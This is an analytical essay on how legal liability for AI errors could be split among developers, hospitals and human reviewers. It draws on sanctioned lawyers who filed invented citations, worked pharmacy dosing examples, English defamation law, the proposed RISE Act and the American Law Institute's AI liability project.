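The closest thing to a natural test of full reviewer liability is the position of lawyers who file AI-written documents. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on, and they cannot pass that duty to the company that made the AI. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge ordered him, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that English lawyers who cite invented cases risk proceedings for contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

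The simple model predicts that lawyers would check every citation. Looking up a case takes a couple of minutes, say $5 of a lawyer's time, and almost always shows whether the case exists. If a sanction and the embarrassment cost the lawyer $20,000, checking saves money on average whenever more than one citation in 4,000 is invented.

Yet the cases have continued. By late 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about material that an AI had invented, many of them involving people without a lawyer. The New York lawyer said he had not known ChatGPT could make cases up. Someone who believes that it never does has no reason to check, however large the sanction. This excuse has become much less plausible since his case made the news. A lawyer today is more likely to know that AI invents cases but assume that a particular brief is fine,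 or that a colleague has checked it.

The count does not show that sanctions have failed. Lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, so the number of invented citations could rise even if each user became more careful. If AI-assisted filings tripled while those with invented citations doubled, the share with invented citations would fall by a third. The database also includes only the invented citations that somebody noticed, and judges and opponents now look for them. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many filings involved AI and how many of those contained invented citations that nobody caught.

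Courts have not settled on sanctions as the only response. Pratt's *Lawyers using AI* reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has consulted on the use of AI in preparing court documents.

Invented citations are an easy case for reviewer liability because the reviewer can find them with little effort and has the authority to remove them. If liability does not stop all of these errors, it will probably be less effective against an AI summary that misstates a real case, which a lawyer can catch only by reading the judgment.

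### The employer pays, and the reviewer hurries

The models treat the user as one person who both makes the effort and pays for the injury. In a hospital, the pharmacist makes the effort, but the employer usually pays for staff mistakes. The pharmacist's own *s* may therefore be close to zero, apart from the risk of losing a job or a licence.

This does not have to reduce checking, because the hospital can pass its incentive on to pharmacists. If the hospital expects to bear 60% of the loss and the error rate is 0.5%, each careful check is worth $180 to it and costs $60. The hospital should therefore allow time for the check and make sure pharmacists use that time to do it.

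But if only one injured patient in ten makes a claim, the same check is worth $18 to the hospital. Its managers see the cost of slow reviews every day, while a claim may come years later and be paid from someone else's budget. They may also share the pharmacists' overconfidence in the AI. Any of these would lead a hospital to set targets for speed and rely on the pharmacists' consciences for accuracy.

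A pharmacist who misses such a target gets into trouble that week, while a careless approval will most likely do no harm and go unnoticed. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on this problem, in which employees rewarded for only one of their tasks neglect the others. Larger damages against the pharmacist would do little to change this, but making the hospital pay more might persuade it to relax the target.

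### Disagreeing with the AI can be riskier than agreeing

A check is useful only if the reviewer acts on what it reveals, and liability can discourage that. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, when the developer is liable, an expert who follows the AI's advice can pass the loss to the developer, but one who takes the risky option against that advice pays for the harm alone. Mock jurors similarly judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI had found.

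Suppose a pharmacist has recalculated a dose and disagrees with the AI. If the pharmacist follows the AI and it is wrong, the pharmacist bears 25% of the loss, and the developer and the hospital bear the rest. If the pharmacist overrules the AI and is wrong, the pharmacist bears all of it. A pharmacist who is 60% sure of their own figure would therefore expect to bear 15% of the loss by following the AI (0.6 × 25%) and 40% by overruling it (0.4 × 100%). Overruling is safer for the pharmacist only above 80% confidence, but the patient is better off with the pharmacist's dose whenever that confidence is above 50%.

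This also reduces the value of checking. A pharmacist who expects to end up 60% or 70% sure will follow the AI anyway, and so gains nothing personally by doing the calculation.

Some deference is sensible when the AI is usually right, and a good pharmacist will consider the AI's accuracy when deciding how confident to be. An added legal penalty for disagreeing with the AI distorts that judgment. A court can limit the distortion by asking what the pharmacist knew and why they chose one dose over the other, and by giving no credit for agreement alone.

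### Rules that penalise looking

Under English defamation law, a company may be less likely to be liable for what its AI writes if nobody reviews it before publication. Defamation is the publication of a statement that seriously harms someone's reputation, so a claimant has to show that the defendant published the statement. Mishcon de Reya report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a company is a publisher if it "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The Taskforce thinks a company is more likely to meet this test if it manually reviews the AI's output beforehand.

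Suppose a website's AI occasionally writes defamatory summaries, and a human reviewer would catch 60% of them. If the site would be liable for every defamatory summary a reviewer missed, but for only 10% of those published without review, then review would cut the number published by 60% and quadruple the site's liability. Review would lower the site's liability only if the site would otherwise be liable for more than 40% of the defamatory summaries it published without review.

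A newspaper has less incentive to leave its AI unsupervised, because the Taskforce also considers a company more likely to be a publisher if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public as part of its business. Review can also help a defendant. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, written about the draft statement, warns that the defences of honest opinion and public interest are unlikely to be available if no person reviewed the output.

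A company that never checks its AI's text may not avoid liability either. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that even the maker of a general-purpose model might count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to stop a defamatory statement from spreading further. They add that nobody yet knows how some of the statutory defences apply to AI. For example, the defence for website operators assumes that somebody posted the statement, so it is hard to apply when software wrote it. Companies that publish AI text only incidentally, such as a shop whose website summarises customers' reviews, probably have the most to gain from not checking it.

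The law on false statements by chatbots creates a similar incentive not to review. According to A&O Shearman, a provider may be less likely to be liable for a statement as its own if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and unreviewed. The label is useful to readers, but a provider that reviewed the output could not honestly use it.

Negligence law, by contrast, encourages professionals to review an AI's output. The Taskforce considers a professional who exercises no oversight likely to be negligent. A solicitor or doctor therefore has little to gain by not checking the output, at least where the risk is a financial loss or an injury to a client or patient.

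Developers may face a similar problem. The Taskforce suggests that a company that releases updates to fix safety risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care to the people its software affects. A&O Shearman recognise the risk that companies will stop releasing such updates, but expect other considerations to outweigh it. A company that left a known danger in place would be more likely to injure someone, and if a court found that it owed a duty anyway, failing to release the update could breach that duty. This reasoning is convincing for the developer of a prescribing tool, which probably owes patients a duty whether or not it issues updates, but less so for the maker of a general-purpose model, which might owe them no duty if it issued none.

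## Rules proposed for dividing liability

Legislators, economists and legal scholars have proposed rules that would settle more of these disputes in advance. A good rule should compensate the patient and encourage the developer to improve the system and the reviewer to check it. The table compares five rules on those points, assuming the developer and the hospital can both pay.

| Who bears the loss | Is the patient paid? | Does the developer have reason to improve the system? | Does the reviewer have reason to check? |
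|---|---|---|---|
| The professional user, if the developer disclosed the system's limits | Usually, but state law might subtract the developer's share | Mainly if buyers can see improvements | Yes |
| The developer, unless the user skipped a required check | Yes | Yes, until users stop checking | Yes, sometimes too much |
| Those who design and deploy the system | Yes | Yes | Less than now |
| The deployer, for the whole review process | Yes, if the process was at fault | Through its price and contribution claims | Through the employer |
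| Whoever the contract names | Yes, since the contract does not bind the patient | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |

### Immunity for developers that disclose

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a bill, would protect developers from civil claims over AI errors when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. The developer must first publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden ones. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failure modes. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, but would otherwise override state law.

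Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It was meant to take effect on 1 December that year, but PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it in a Senate committee in mid-2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

In the prescription example, a developer that had published everything required would owe nothing for the overdose, and the patient could recover only from the hospital and the pharmacist. The bill has no rule for the developer's 40% share. If a state applied several liability and let the jury assign fault to the developer despite its immunity, the patient would receive only $600,000.

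The strongest argument against the bill is that professionals would pay for errors they could not realistically have caught. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* discusses a similar question about AI liability in general and expresses doubt that users with little technical expertise should bear all the risk. The bill protects developers only when the user is a licensed professional, but a small clinic may know no more about AI than any other small business.

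Supporters answer that disclosure tells professionals when to distrust the tool. The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* adds that differing state rules discourage investment and that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

Economic theory partly supports the emphasis on disclosure. User liability gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy that buyers cannot see. But in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, user liability gives both sides the right incentives if accuracy is public, because buyers will then pay for a safer product. A model card would have to be very informative to make accuracy public in this sense, because a hospital needs to know how often the software errs on its own patients and may not be able to learn that from the developer's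 test results.

The model also assumes that the user can pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005), who found that it may be desirable to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. Adding such a rule to the RISE Act would protect patients of small clinics, although developers would lose some of the certainty the bill offers them.

Under the bill, a developer that discovers misplaced decimal points has 30 days to revise its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. This limit weakens the duty to update, because the developer could argue that a pharmacist who never read the documents would have approved the order anyway.

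The patient might contest the developer's immunity by citing the bill's definition of a professional, which includes someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A pharmacist who must approve an order every twenty seconds arguably does not exercise that judgment. The developer's immunity could then depend on whether the hospital had arranged a real review.

### Developer liability if the user checked

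De Chiara and colleagues analyse a conditional rule that makes the user liable for an error if the user skipped the check, and the developer liable if the user checked. In the prescription example, the hospital would owe the whole $1,000,000 if a log showed that the pharmacist approved the order without reading it. If the pharmacist had recalculated the dose but missed the error, and could prove that the check was done, the developer would owe the full amount.

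The rule gives the hospital too strong an incentive to check. Suppose, as before, that a check costs $60 and catches 60% of errors, and that each missed error causes $100,000 of harm. The hospital bears the whole expected loss if it skips the check, but if it pays for the check, the developer bears the loss from any error that slips through. The hospital therefore saves money by checking whenever the AI's error rate exceeds 0.06%, although the check's benefit to society exceeds its cost only when the error rate is above 0.1%.

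A reviewer can gain financially from a check that catches almost no errors. If the error rate is 0.5% and the check catches only 1% of the errors, it prevents $5 of harm per order but moves $495 of expected liability to the developer. De Chiara and colleagues find a similar problem in their model when the activity is fairly safe. The expert checks only to shift liability and goes ahead whatever the check reveals. This is more likely when the check is bad at finding hallucinations.

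The developer has a strong reason to improve a poor system. At an error rate of 0.5%, the hospital checks the orders, and the developer pays an average of $200 per order for the errors that remain. Adding the $1 automatic dose check cuts the error rate to 0.05%. The hospital then stops checking and bears the remaining average loss of $50 per order, while the developer owes nothing. The developer now has little reason to improve the software further unless buyers can see the difference, so De Chiara and colleagues prefer ordinary developer liability once the technology is accurate enough that nobody checks it.

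The rule's main weakness is the proof it requires. The user must prove that the check happened, which is hard when a log shows only that an order stayed open for two minutes. The user may also have to prove that the check found nothing wrong, because otherwise the rule would protect a user who ignored an error. De Chiara and colleagues accept that the litigation might cost too much.

They reply that the second kind of proof matters less when professionals have a reputation to protect. A pharmacist who finds a tenfold overdose has good reasons to stop it even if the developer would pay for the injury. Software could reduce the first problem by requiring the pharmacist to enter a dose before it shows the AI's dose. That would record an independent calculation, provided the pharmacist had no other way to see the AI's draft.

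### Liability for humans outside the loop

Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) that the law should move responsibility away from reviewers and concentrate on the decisions of the people who choose an AI's data and design, train and test it. She thinks companies can use a reviewer as a liability shield, which prevents a court from properly examining an unsafe product. In her view, reviewers usually cannot intervene knowledgeably because they do not know what decisions the AI can make or how it can fail.

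*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a statute with duties covering design, testing, governance and feedback, and a right for injured people to sue. It does not set out to decide how courts should allocate liability in particular cases. One way to apply the idea to the prescription example would be to divide the pharmacist's 25% between the developer and the hospital in proportion to their own shares. The developer would then owe about $533,000 and the hospital about $467,000. Because the hospital, as employer, already pays the pharmacist's share, the change would shift about $133,000 of liability from the hospital to the developer.

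Placing more liability on the developer gives it more reason to improve the software. The European Union's strict liability for defective software and Britain's immunity for people in self-driving cars also shift responsibility toward developers. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* adds an argument about cost, based on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can make its system easier to understand once, whereas every hospital would have to pay separately for extra review. Similarly, in the prescription example, an automatic dose check costs $1 an order and a pharmacist's check costs $60.

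Critics can object that reviewers may stop checking if they no longer face liability. Tschider's account of what reviewers can do suggests that their checks added little safety anyway if they cannot supervise the AI knowledgeably. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the human's control.

This reply works for an AI that finds patterns no radiologist can see. It is much weaker when an AI recommends a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5, because a pharmacist can recalculate the dose in a minute or two. Removing the pharmacist's liability in such cases could mean losing a useful check.

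Other pressures might keep reviewers checking the AI's output. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, experts who care enough about their reputations may check even when the developer would pay for the harm. Developer liability can even lead them to check too much, because it encourages them to use an AI so unreliable that they would otherwise have chosen the safe option without consulting it. A pharmacist also has a licence to protect. But the pharmacist may not control how long each check lasts, and a hospital with less to lose has less reason to pay for slow reviews.

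Cost is another objection if the rule makes companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that supporters of strict liability overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. Health insurance can pay for an injured patient's treatment without a lawsuit, while a liability insurer normally waits to pay until the parties have settled or a court has found its customer liable. Htin also fears that strict liability could discourage companies from releasing open-source models, because they cannot control how others use them.

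### Liability for the whole review process

A fourth approach would make the hospital, as the deployer, liable for the whole process because it sets the conditions of review, and would shield from liability a reviewer who followed a sound procedure.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) provides much of the reasoning for this approach, although it recommends regulation rather than a new liability rule. It criticises lawmakers for adding a person to an automated decision without considering how the two will work together. It argues that a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility for the final decision if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Otherwise the reviewer may be a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame without being able to affect the result.

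One proposed model is nuclear regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators required certain applicants to design control rooms using current research on human performance. The regulator's guidelines run to 563 pages and cover displays, alarms and workstations. This approach is much more demanding than a rule that a human must approve an AI system's output.

Crootof and colleagues also describe how an organisation or a legal system can place conflicting demands on a reviewer. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult a database before supplying controlled drugs such as opioids. NarxCare, a program used for these checks, gives patients a risk score. Its maker insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the program wrongly flags cancer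 patients for visiting several doctors. Doctors who notice such a mistake have a strong reason to stay quiet and refuse the drug.

Htin proposes a negligence rule based on similar concerns. A deployer would be negligent if it made a person responsible for an AI without designing the work around human abilities and training that person to handle failures. For example, a hospital could be liable for failing to run simulations in which its diagnostic AI reports a nonexistent finding.

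In the prescription example, the patient's claim would focus on the 20-second limit and the missing training. The hospital would owe the $1,000,000 and could claim $400,000 from the developer for its share. The pharmacist would owe nothing if they had followed a sound procedure, but would lose that protection if they had approved the order without reading it when there was time to check.

Protecting the pharmacist from liability would rarely reduce the patient's compensation, since the hospital already pays for its employees' mistakes. It would mainly prevent the hospital from demanding the money back from the pharmacist, and it might make pharmacists more willing to report near misses. But the protection must depend on what the pharmacist did, because if a signed checklist were enough, pharmacists could sign it without doing the checks.

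The hardest problem is deciding how strict to be with the deployer. If the hospital is liable only for a careless process, it may write an impressive procedure that staff have no time to follow, but making it liable for every error that gets through means it pays for mistakes no reviewer could have caught. Htin recognises that asking a doctor to verify something only the AI can perceive makes the burden of checking practically infinite.

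Htin proposes combining the deployer's duty with duties on the developer. When an AI causes an unexplained injury, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would help courts judge a hospital's procedure by its results.

Htin is too optimistic in expecting a breach to be "mathematically evident" when a deployer skips cheap design work and serious harm follows. The court would still have to estimate how likely the harm was before it happened, and the patient would have to prove that the design work would have prevented it.

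### Contracts and insurance

Developers and hospitals can already divide many losses by contract. A licence may cap the developer's liability, include an indemnity (a promise by one party to cover the other's losses), or require a pharmacist to review every draft. Tschider objects that companies also use such terms to make consumers supervise AI they cannot understand.

Contracts can also move liability towards the developer. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues think this could both encourage customers to buy the software and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, since Microsoft would bear the cost. A developer of prescribing software could similarly promise to protect hospitals if they were sued over wrong doses.

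An injured patient is not bound by either kind of agreement, because a contract cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. Suppose the licence makes the hospital indemnify the developer for any order that a pharmacist did not properly review. The patient can still recover the developer's $400,000 share from the developer, which then claims it from the hospital. The hospital therefore pays the whole $1,000,000, and the developer has less reason to improve the software. If the hospital goes bankrupt, the developer still owes the patient its share but can recover little of it from the hospital.

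However, a contract can affect the patient indirectly. In *Sampson*, the Alabama heart-test case, the software company's licence helped defeat the negligence claim against it, although the patient had not signed the licence.

Insurance exclusions can leave the hospital liable but without enough money to pay. For example, the hospital's policy might exclude injuries from AI output that no professional reviewed. After the overdose, the insurer could argue that a three-second approval was not a review. If the insurer won and the hospital could not pay the full award itself, the patient might recover only part of it.

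The main objection to relying on contracts is that patients have no part in the negotiations. A large developer can insist on terms that a small clinic would not otherwise choose, and both companies may ignore harm if they expect nobody to sue over it. A defender of contracts can reply that the companies understand the system better than a court does and can set a price that reflects the risk. Insurers can encourage precautions by charging less to hospitals that take them. Htin adds that insurers see accidents across many customers, so they can notice patterns that one company might miss or hide. These arguments are most convincing when injured patients can find out what happened and the companies have enough money to pay them.

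### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which the Institute's Council approved in October 2024, is developing nonbinding principles for courts, regulators and technologists. It focuses on bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld leads the drafting with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School.

The Institute has not published a draft, and only members and project participants can read the working versions. In Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld said that the first part covers companies that provide AI and that he is leaving the liability of users for "round two". The project therefore has no public position yet on how to divide a loss between a developer and a reviewer.

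Geistfeld divides responsibility among providers according to what each one controls. The company that trains a general-purpose model chooses its original data, so it has the main responsibility for problems in that data. A company that adapts the model for medicine is responsible for the medical data it adds. Companies closer to the finished system's use have the duty to monitor it. In the prescription example, this would help divide the developer's 40% among several software companies. The same reasoning could later make the hospital responsible for staffing and speed, since it controls both.

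The drafters must also decide when software is a product and when it is a service, which affects whether strict liability can apply. Geistfeld said advisers were lukewarm about his first attempt. The project has about 60 advisers, including senior lawyers from leading AI companies, practising lawyers and law professors.

Causation may be even harder, and the drafters had not worked through it by May 2026. Geistfeld warned that a duty of care means nothing if no victim can ever prove that a breach caused the injury, but he still wants victims to have to prove their case. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability, under which a failure that would not normally happen without a defect can be evidence of one, even if nobody can identify the exact flaw. A patient could then use the tenfold overdose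 itself as evidence without explaining why the AI wrote 50 milligrams.

The American Law Institute scheduled discussion of another preliminary draft of its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* for 30 October 2026, according to a meeting notice. Each part needs approval from the Council and then from the Institute's members. Geistfeld expects the project to take "easily a decade", though he thinks courts will start citing the drafts before then.
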